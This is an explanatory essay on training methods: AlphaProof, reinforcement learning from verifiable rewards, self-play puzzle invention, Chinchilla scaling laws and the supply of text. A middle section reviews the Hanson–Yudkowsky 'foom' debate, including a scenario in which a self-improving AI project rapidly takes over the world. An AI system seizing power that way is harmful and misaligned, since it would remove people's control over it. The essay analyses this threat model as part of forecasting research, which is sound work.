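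AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, treats Lean much as AlphaZero treated chess. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with three billion parameters that takes the current state of a proof, suggests promising next steps and estimates how much work remains. A tree search uses these outputs to explore possible proofs. Each step subtracts one point from the score, which favors short proofs. When a step splits the problem into several parts, the search has to solve them all, and the score depends on the longest part.

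A chess program can reach any position by playing on from the opening, but mathematics has no such starting point, so AlphaProof needed a supply of problems. People had written very few in Lean, so DeepMind had a language model translate about one million ordinary mathematics problems into 80 million Lean versions. A bad translation did little harm because it was still a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

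AlphaProof also had a long education before it began practising:

- It learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics.
- It then imitated about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
- The main reinforcement learning phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 219 TPU-years. AlphaZero's chess run took about five, on much older chips.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof can keep learning after it is given the problem. It generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before returning to the original. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students and the Putnam competition for undergraduates, this method solved about 15 percentage points more problems than searching for twelve TPU-hours on each. It could take hundreds of TPU-days per problem.

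At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems that weren't about geometry, including the hardest in the competition. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that four solutions out of six would have earned a silver medal, although the systems needed days of computation, far longer than the students had.

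Other provers soon went further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also produced Lean versions of solutions to previously open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. So extensive practice with a reliable checker works well outside games, although AlphaProof started from human mathematics.

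### Verifiable rewards in language models

Language models can learn in a similar way without Lean, from verifiable rewards, and nobody has to write worked solutions for them to copy. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each one against a known answer or a set of tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

In a common version of the method, an attempt's effect on training depends on how it compares with the others in its group:

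advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes 32 attempts and four are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each wrong one gets about −0.4. If all 32 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

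The method therefore needs a pretrained model that sometimes succeeds. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of 32 attempts has a 97% chance of containing at least one success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 300 contains a success. A model with random parameters, choosing from 100,000 tokens, would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. AlphaZero didn't have this problem, because even games between two random players sometimes end in checkmate.

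*Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a smaller system for writing Lean proofs. Its developers selected theorems for reinforcement learning by difficulty, keeping those with 2 to 16 successful proofs in 32 attempts. This kept the training problems from being too easy or too hard, as an evenly matched opponent does in chess.

The largest AI companies publish few details of such training. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, OpenAI disclosed that it trained its GPT-5.6 models with reinforcement learning, rewarding chains of reasoning that led to successful outputs. The training data came from the public web, licensing partners, users and paid human trainers. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the hundreds of mathematics papers OpenAI posted in October 2026 came from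 an unreleased model. That model may have been trained differently.

### Models that invent their own problems

Verifiable rewards remove the need for worked solutions, but people still have to supply the problems and usually the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the need for those too. Their language model invents programming puzzles as the proposer and attempts them as the solver.

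Every puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. For the first two kinds, the proposer writes only the program and the input. The computer runs the program to get the output, so the proposer doesn't need to know the answer to its own puzzle. The process began from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

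The proposer earns a reward that depends on s, the solver's success rate over several attempts:

proposer's reward = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1
proposer's reward = 0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer earns 0.875 for a puzzle that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, 0.125 for one that the solver gets right seven times in eight, and nothing for one that the solver always or never gets right. This scheme rewards the proposer for making puzzles that are hard but possible, and for making them harder as the solver improves.

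Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard programming and mathematics problems written by people. The scores below average the two subjects:

| Starting model | Parameters | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
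| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder beat the best comparable model, which had practised on 57,000 human-selected problems and scored 48.6. Qwen2.5-Coder's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points even though it had practised only on code, while models trained on human-selected programming problems gained an average of 0.65 points.

The advantage was mostly in programming, however. In mathematics, the model trained on self-invented puzzles scored 39.1, while the best model trained on human-selected mathematics problems scored 45.8. The self-invented puzzles were a good substitute for human ones in programming, the subject they covered, but only a partial substitute in mathematics.

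"Zero data" also refers only to this last stage of training. Absolute Zero's models set their own exercises, but unlike AlphaZero, which started from scratch, they had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. The results depended heavily on the starting model. Llama began with a much lower score and gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for a Llama model trained on human-selected problems.

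### Will experience outgrow human data?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that this dependence on people will fade. They say that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that imitation can't produce discoveries that no human has made. They propose using data that a system generates by acting and observing the results, because such data can keep improving as the system does. A fixed recipe for producing synthetic data would soon fall behind the system.

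"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, cites AlphaProof as an early example of a system that learns from its own experience. AlphaProof trained on around a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million of its own. The paper argues that future systems would learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on measurable consequences in the world. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a teaching assistant from exam results. The user would set the goal, a neural network would turn it into a combination of such measurements, and the user's satisfaction would help correct that combination over time.

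Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on this idea. Fortune (2026) reports that he became a director in January 2026, after leaving Google DeepMind, and that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. It was Europe's largest ever seed round (a startup's first major round of investment). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the investors Huang and Lin, says the London company is building a "superlearner" that will learn everything from experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. *The Superlearner*, by Index Ventures, another investor, adds that the superlearner won't rely on human data and might eventually rediscover language, science and mathematics for itself.

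This is more radical than AlphaProof, Absolute Zero, or Silver and Sutton's paper, in which they allow that a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of independent learning. The best precedent for it is AlphaGo Zero, which became stronger than its predecessor after DeepMind removed human games from its training, and the worst is AlphaStar's score of 149.

The main objection is that most real tasks have neither a fast simulator nor a clear score. Maini (2026), in *Periodic Labs*, gives the example of whether a compound superconducts at a given temperature. Only an experiment can settle that, and most of the relevant ones haven't been run. Even where a score exists, it may come slowly. If a million people learning Spanish each took an exam every month, their teaching assistant would need 44 months to collect as many results as AlphaZero got from chess in nine hours. The scores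 might also reward teaching to the exam over teaching people to speak.

Silver and Sutton accept much of this. They write that earlier reinforcement learning systems never moved from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They think language models now make that move possible, because these models can already operate computers, run code and reason about unfamiliar tasks. This argument supports adding experience to pretrained models more than it supports starting from nothing. They also concede that learning from physical experience can go no faster than the experiments it depends on. New drugs would still need trials that can't finish overnight, and they say such delays may act as "a natural brake" on how quickly AI can improve itself.

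## Did AlphaZero show that AI can overtake people suddenly?

Two months before AlphaZero appeared, AlphaGo Zero revived an argument about whether AI might overtake people at everything as abruptly as it had at Go. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began that argument on a blog in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI able to redesign itself might become far smarter than anything else on Earth within weeks or hours, an event he called "foom". Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* describes the scenario as a "small project machine in a basement" that could take over the world after, say, a weekend. Hanson found this very unlikely. He thought that powerful minds need a great many parts and much accumulated knowledge, and that AI projects would trade improvements with one another, so no small project could outgrow all the rest combined. In the terms of the debate,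 Yudkowsky emphasized "architecture", the basic design of a mind, and Hanson emphasized "content", the things a mind has learned.

### The exchange of October 2017

AlphaGo Zero looked like a test case, because it had a simple design and had learned nothing from people. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence for his side. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People built up their knowledge of Go over centuries. AlphaGo Zero discarded all of it and played better than the versions that had used it.
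2. The program was simple. It consisted of neural networks and a search, with no hand-made features and no specialised components from other companies.
3. One laboratory pulled far ahead of everyone else, which shouldn't happen if AI progress depends on a whole industry of suppliers.
4. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that matches against people had lost their point.
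5. Therefore, neither accumulated human knowledge nor the need for a wide industry is a dependable barrier to rapid gains, and such gains don't even require an AI that improves itself.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero lacked some ingredient that makes people much more general. He reasoned that if AI progress were going to be slow and piecemeal even with that ingredient, a program without it shouldn't have advanced so fast. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

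Yudkowsky anticipated that Hanson could object that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself, while the real world is full of facts that even a very fast thinker would need a long time to gather. He asked anyone who relied on that claim about the real world to write it down as an assumption and look out for evidence against it. Much of today's disagreement about data is over this assumption.

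Hanson replied that he had never ruled out fast progress on narrow tasks. He was asking how quickly one system could improve relative to the rest of the world, over a range of tasks about as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting long lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most useful software combines such tools in ways so complicated that managing the complexity is the main difficulty, and he expected broad intelligence to be similar. We'd also expect a big discovery now and then even if the rate of big discoveries weren't rising.

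Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what evidence would settle the matter. Hanson thought the best evidence was how complex broadly capable systems turn out to be. The human brain was the only example at the time, but he expected AI systems to provide others. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examples of single "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system could also change his mind. Yudkowsky's test was whether AI could quickly learn what had taken human culture centuries. Hanson conceded that neither view could easily be proved wrong.

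Yudkowsky's first two premises hold up fairly well, though people still chose the learning method and supplied the rules. The third is weaker. DeepMind's lead was large but short, because it published its methods. Others, including Facebook and Wu, had built on them by 2019, much as Hanson would have expected. The short lead is only partly reassuring, because even a year or two would be ample for a system that improved within weeks.

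### How big was the jump in Go?

The fourth premise, about the two years, depends on where we start counting. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that programs had passed the level of a human beginner by 1987 and took more than 30 years to get from that level to superhuman play in 2017. Yudkowsky's two years cover only the end of that period.

Some of AlphaGo's late improvement also came from more hardware. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), written just before the match against Lee Sedol, compares versions of AlphaGo that ran on different machines. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best earlier programs. The largest version used 280 GPUs and 1,920 ordinary processors. More hardware alone raised AlphaGo from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000, or from the level of a strong amateur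 to that of a professional. Brundage infers that human players may occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill levels, so a program that improves at a steady rate can still pass through it quickly.

DeepMind's team was also unusually large, with 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two working on a rival program. Records of earlier matches are hard to compare because the programs ran on such different hardware. It ranged from two-core laptops at an event in 2014 to AlphaGo's 1,202 processors a year later, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

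AlphaGo didn't surprise everyone either. In 2011, the forecaster Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. The widely repeated estimate that success was ten years away came from individual experts, and Brundage knew of no proper survey. But progress slowed after 2011, so redoing Yamashita's calculation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date.

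Brundage's point about hardware can't explain the success of AlphaGo Zero, which used far fewer chips than the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol and easily beat it. Brundage had written that success through self-play alone should raise our estimate of how general such methods are.

In September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to put a figure on the whole jump. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to advance fairly smoothly, so a big jump would have been awkward for him. He began by guessing that AlphaGo Zero had arrived about six years ahead of schedule. He measured this in "stones", a unit based on the head starts that stronger Go players give weaker ones. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked the unit in hindsight to make the trend look smooth, and said that the obvious measure was Elo. Christiano then redid the sum in Elo points, using a gain of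 about 3,200 points since 2012 and an earlier trend of about 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years' worth of progress

16 − 5 years that had actually passed = 11 years ahead of schedule

He subtracted at least two years because AlphaGo Zero played on better hardware, and noted that ratings based on self-play tend to exaggerate differences at the top. His overall estimate was about ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

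AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate arrived at once. Its threshold is also ten years, with jumps of 10 to 100 years classed as moderate and anything above that as large. The project examined 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found that 20 had at least one of ten years or more. Nuclear weapons jumped about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per kilogram of explosive, though they don't seem to have been a clear advance in explosive power per dollar. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, chess programs had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, and the most notable one, in 2008, was four years.

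Go isn't among the completed studies. *Discontinuous Progress* quotes an earlier AI Impacts list of research ideas, which included Go, adjusted for hardware, as a "particularly important" case to check. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also leaves open whether AlphaZero was a discontinuity. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The piece adds that a real jump on a measure people were already trying to improve would make further jumps around AGI seem more likely.

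Go strength was such a measure, and Christiano's estimate puts it right at the threshold. But he deducted only for the hardware used during play, not for the thousands of chips that produced the training games or for the much larger team. No earlier Go project had either. Counting all of this spending would probably make the jump smaller than ten years, though nobody has worked out by how much.

Yudkowsky would say such adjustments miss the point. In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argues that AlphaGo used little technology that earlier AI lacked, yet broke the trend in Go performance. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas might have far less than 95% of the final system's ability. If so, steady growth in ideas and spending could still produce a sudden change in what AI can do.

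### EfficientZero and the crowded field

Christiano attributed the jump to how few people had been working on the problem. He told Yudkowsky and Cotra that a field with little investment still has easy gains to be made, and a well-funded newcomer can make many of them at once. As a technology becomes valuable, more people work on it and each advance becomes a smaller share of the total. He expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes or solar panels. Nuclear weapons were the most abrupt case he could think of, and he thought Yudkowsky was predicting something even more abrupt. Christiano granted that if AI's work on improving AI progressed as AlphaZero had, "it would happen extremely fast".

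Two months later, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over EfficientZero, a descendant of AlphaZero that had learned Atari video games from about two hours of play per game. Yudkowsky first said that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view", because he saw it as a leap in a kind of AI that DeepMind had worked on seriously and that he considered close to the path to AGI.

They agreed that the natural measure was how much more play the previous best program would have needed to reach the same scores. The writer Gwern had guessed about four times as much. Christiano thought the true figure might be higher but used Gwern's. He roughly estimated that the field had improved about fourfold two years earlier and twofold the year after that, so another factor of four wasn't extraordinary. The previous record belonged to a small academic group, and MuZero, the DeepMind program that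 EfficientZero built on, hadn't held the record even when it came out. Combining the academics' method with MuZero's search was an obvious step, though it took a lot of work.

Yudkowsky replied that if big leaps can happen in areas where few people have been working, the research that finally produces AGI might also come from such an area. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected any line of research close to transforming the world to attract far more work than language models had by 2021, because the potential profits would be so large.

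Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, pressed Christiano on why DeepMind had left this gain for others to find when it apparently believed that learning from less experience was an important step towards AGI. Christiano doubted that DeepMind cared much about learning Atari games in two hours, and said he would have been more surprised if it had tried seriously and failed.

Christiano said a clever idea from an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view if it led to a big commercial application. For instance, he would have been "actually for real surprised" if the EfficientZero paper had supplied what was still missing for useful robots.

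EfficientZero is little evidence for either view, because both allowed for it. It was hard to find an event that only one of them allowed for. For example, Christiano predicted that in 2024 machines would translate text about as well as an above-average bilingual person, with little profit for anyone, and Yudkowsky expected much the same. Christiano offered to bet on almost any question about AI, while Yudkowsky said his own view implied that most of the future isn't very predictable. This makes Yudkowsky's position harder to refute, but he also gets less credit when something surprising happens.

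The most general AI systems since then have been language models, which come from a field with enormous investment. That fits Christiano's expectation about where such systems would come from, but it doesn't rule out a later jump from another field.

### What language models did to both positions

By 2023 there were AI systems broad enough to apply Hanson's own test. A retrospective from that year, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, went through roughly 700 pages of the debate in search of predictions that later events could check. The main ones were:

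| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help the others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
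| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Will AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Not much, with the right design | Yes | Hard to call |

Overall, the retrospective puts Hanson slightly ahead, mostly because of computing power. In 2008, Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer of the day, or possibly one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person. From 2012 to 2020, the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. Over roughly the same period, better algorithms reduced the computation needed for one standard image-recognition task by a factor of 44.

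Several readers disputed this verdict in the comments. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have got further with the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, than with a shipment of modern chips. That may be true, but they would still have needed to build a supercomputer to use it, rather than a machine in a basement.

Readers also objected to the verdict on sharing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that developers routinely attach one trained network to another and sometimes average the parameters of two related networks. Critics replied that companies usually train each new language model from scratch, and that developers can't simply combine what two separately trained models have learned. Both descriptions are accurate. Methods spread easily between projects, as Hanson predicted, but learned knowledge spreads less easily, often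 when developers train one model on text generated by another.

AlphaGo Zero was supposed to have answered the question about human knowledge, but language models give evidence for both sides. They have a simple, uniform design and can write code, translate and discuss law without a separate module for each. That seems to count against Hanson, who had favoured Cyc and expected AI to use Cyc's hand-coded facts well before it could learn from ordinary writing. Yudkowsky later said that reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". However, the retrospective found no clear statement in the debate that simple designs would generalise this well. Yudkowsky had said that a human-level AI would be able to do many different jobs, and that about ten key insights might be enough to build one.

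Hanson's supporters can answer that the simple design is useless until it has absorbed a large part of everything people have written. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that one Google paper on a language model credited 18 people for work on the data, more than for the architecture. AlphaStar, an earlier system, also depended on human data, and it played very poorly when its developers took away the human games.

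Even Hanson's test of complexity partly supports both sides. The program that trains a language model can be fairly short, which favors Yudkowsky's view, but the trained model's parameters store an immense amount of detail, as Hanson's view would suggest. Hanson seems to have been wrong mainly about how the detail would get in. He imagined a large community of people building it piece by piece, but a general learning method extracted it from text that people had written for other reasons.

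One reader of the retrospective divided the credit between Yudkowsky and Hanson in a way that seems about right. The reader thought Yudkowsky did better on how soon powerful AI might come and how general its design would be, while Hanson did better on the importance of computing power, huge investments and large companies that sell their products to the world. The reader also favored Hanson on human knowledge, because the most useful systems relied so heavily on imitating people.

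In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that AlphaZero and the rise of deep learning had changed his views a lot. He had concentrated on AI that rewrites itself, because this was his strongest answer to Hanson, and had overlooked the duller possibility that someone could throw "10,000 TPUs at something" and get rapid progress. He still thought his argument about self-improvement was correct for more advanced AI. But Ngo thought that anyone told in 2008 that such a surprise was coming should have become less sure that self-improvement was the right thing to focus on.

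Another commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argued that AlphaGo Zero was still the better guide to the future. In the commenter's view, a system that imitates human writing might level off near human ability, just as a perfect imitator of chimpanzees would be only as capable as a chimpanzee. A system that makes its own training data would not have that limit. Others replied that predicting text well requires understanding whatever produced it, which can take more than human ability. Developers have since combined the two approaches by giving pretrained models long practice with verifiable rewards. These language models resemble the original AlphaGo, which also started from human examples. AlphaGo Zero learned without such examples a year and a half later, but nobody has yet built a system that is as general as a language model and learns without human writing.

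## How much data does a language model need, and is there enough?

The amount of text a language model needs depends mainly on the model's size. Developers try to estimate this amount before an expensive training run. They train many smaller models, measure their errors and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data.

Researchers measure the error as a loss. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. An average loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in seven.

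### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants.

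- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of training text.

The original fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, but it contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs by measuring the position and colour of the dots in one of the published graphs, then fitted the formula again. The published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed the cause: its fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. The corrected version is

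L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

By this formula, doubling the parameters or the tokens cuts the corresponding term by a little over a fifth. Halving either term takes about seven times as many parameters or tokens, so each improvement requires a larger increase than the last.

### Why size and data should grow together

Training a standard language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

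training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

With a fixed budget, a developer who wants a larger model therefore has to train it on less text. The table uses the corrected formula to compare four ways to divide the same budget.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
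| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |
| 1.12 trillion | 87.5 billion | 0.031 | 0.207 | 2.056 |

Suppose the developer makes the model 1% larger and trains it on 1% fewer tokens. The size term falls by about α percent and the data term rises by about β percent. The change is worthwhile as long as α times the size term is greater than β times the data term, so the best split is where the two are equal:

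α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

A model at this point is "compute-optimal". As the budget grows, the two terms have to shrink together, and because α and β are nearly equal, N and D must grow at nearly the same rate. With the corrected constants, a budget 100 times as large is best spent training a model about 11 times as large on about 9 times as much text.

Earlier, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had instead recommended using most extra computation to train larger models. By its estimate, a hundred times as much computation called for a model 29 times as large but only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters and which developers gradually lower during training. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and measured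 losses partway through, when the learning rate was still too high for a run of that length. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a suitable schedule, and distorted the estimate of how much extra text helps. Many of the team's models were also very small.

Hoffmann's team tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. This took about the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects.

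Twenty tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb. It implies that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, should have trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. A compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need about 216 trillion.

### The most that size alone can save

A larger model needs less text to reach the same loss. We can find how far the amount of text can fall by starting from a compute-optimal model and letting its size go to infinity while holding the loss fixed.

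At the optimum, the size term equals β/α times the data term, so together they come to

(1 + β/α) × B/D^β

An infinitely large model has no size term. If it trains on a smaller amount of text, D′, it reaches the same loss when

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

which gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Only α and β remain, so the answer is the same whatever the size of the original model:

original constants: (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

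corrected constants: (1 + 0.3658/0.3478)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 7.1

An infinitely large Chinchilla would still need about 200 billion tokens. Most of the saving is also out of reach in practice, because the required size rises steeply. These figures use the corrected constants:

| Share of the original text | Model size | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| One quarter | 17 times | 4.3 times |
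| One sixth | about 450 times | about 75 times |
| One seventh | about 240,000 times | about 35,000 times |

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel does the same calculation with the original constants and rounds the result to 10. He uses it to argue that larger models alone can't match people's sample efficiency. That comparison depends on how we count the data people learn from.

### What the formula leaves out

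The factor of seven or eight applies when a standard network is trained to predict the next token, using each piece of text once. Methods that use extra computation to learn more from a small dataset can do better than the formula predicts.

Even for ordinary training, applying the formula to an infinitely large model extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Hoffmann's team fitted it to models with at most 16 billion parameters and had only two large runs to compare. The formula also assumes that model size and data contribute separately to the loss, so the size term can vanish while the data term stays the same. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the two interact. On one large collection of training runs, the new formula's errors were about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when predicting larger models and less than half when predicting larger datasets, but it was hardly better for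 the furthest extrapolations.

Making a model very large may also reduce the text it needs by less than the calculation suggests. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that adding parameters far beyond the number suited to a dataset helps less and less, and that too many can make the loss worse.

The constants also depend on the text. Hoffmann's team found that model size and data should also grow together for a different web dataset and for computer code, but Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which models trained on better text needed fewer tokens per parameter. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so we can't use it to judge whether a model can prepare a tax return, or how many examples it would need to learn how.

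### How much text recent models have used

Disclosed training sets have grown about a hundredfold since GPT-3:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all | 0.3 trillion |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | all | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | all | 15 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion |
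| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion |

The last three rows come from *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Other recent models used less data. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion.

Llama 3 70B trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, ten times what the Chinchilla rule recommends. Developers exceed the rule on purpose because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it only minimises the loss for a given training budget, and a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The rule is also hard to apply to the newer models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, but about 670 per parameter in use.

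These totals can include repeated text and also include synthetic data, so they don't measure the amount of distinct human writing. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists each source's original size, the number of passes over it and the resulting "effective" number of tokens. A.X K2's developers generated new material with stronger models and increased the share of software engineering and tool use. In the datasets that accompany *K2-Horizon* (2026), web and question-answering text makes up only about a quarter of the total by file size, and most of the rest is worked reasoning, rewritten text and practice tasks. Tokens also differ in length between models. Motif 3's are unusually long, so its 12.5 trillion would be more than 15 trillion by other models' counts.

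Developers rarely publish enough to separate these ingredients. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 27 models, or groups of models, that anyone can download but whose training data and code are mostly unavailable. Developers disclosed the amount of data for 23 of them but did not adequately disclose the mix of subjects for any. Less is known about the leading closed models. Patel estimates that they were trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, a range too wide to show how close their developers are to running out of text.

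### Reading the same text again

A developer who is short of text can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. A model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that made a single pass over 178 billion.

They then extended the Chinchilla formula by replacing D with the amount of new text that would be equally useful:

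D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the amount of distinct text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant of about 15. For 100 billion distinct tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion |
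| No limit | No limit | 1.6 trillion |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on four times as much text, but after about sixteen passes there is little left to gain. The formula for predicting these gains is too optimistic for some long runs. For example, a model that made 44 passes got worse partway through. Mixing in Python programs also helped, and could double the effective amount of data even when the tests involved only ordinary language.

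### How much text there is

The standard estimate is from the research group Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper gives an 80% chance that language models will fully use this stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

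The estimate starts from the size of the web. Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page. Allowing for uncertainty, they got about 510 trillion tokens. They judged that 10% to 40% of this was good enough to train on and that repeated passes could make it worth three to five times as much. If a fifth is usable and repetition triples its value, for example, the result is

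510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion

So the famous 300 trillion contains perhaps 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

The group had forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It revised the forecast because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, and training repeatedly on the same text did less harm than expected. The stock of usable text therefore depends on training methods as well as on how much people have written.

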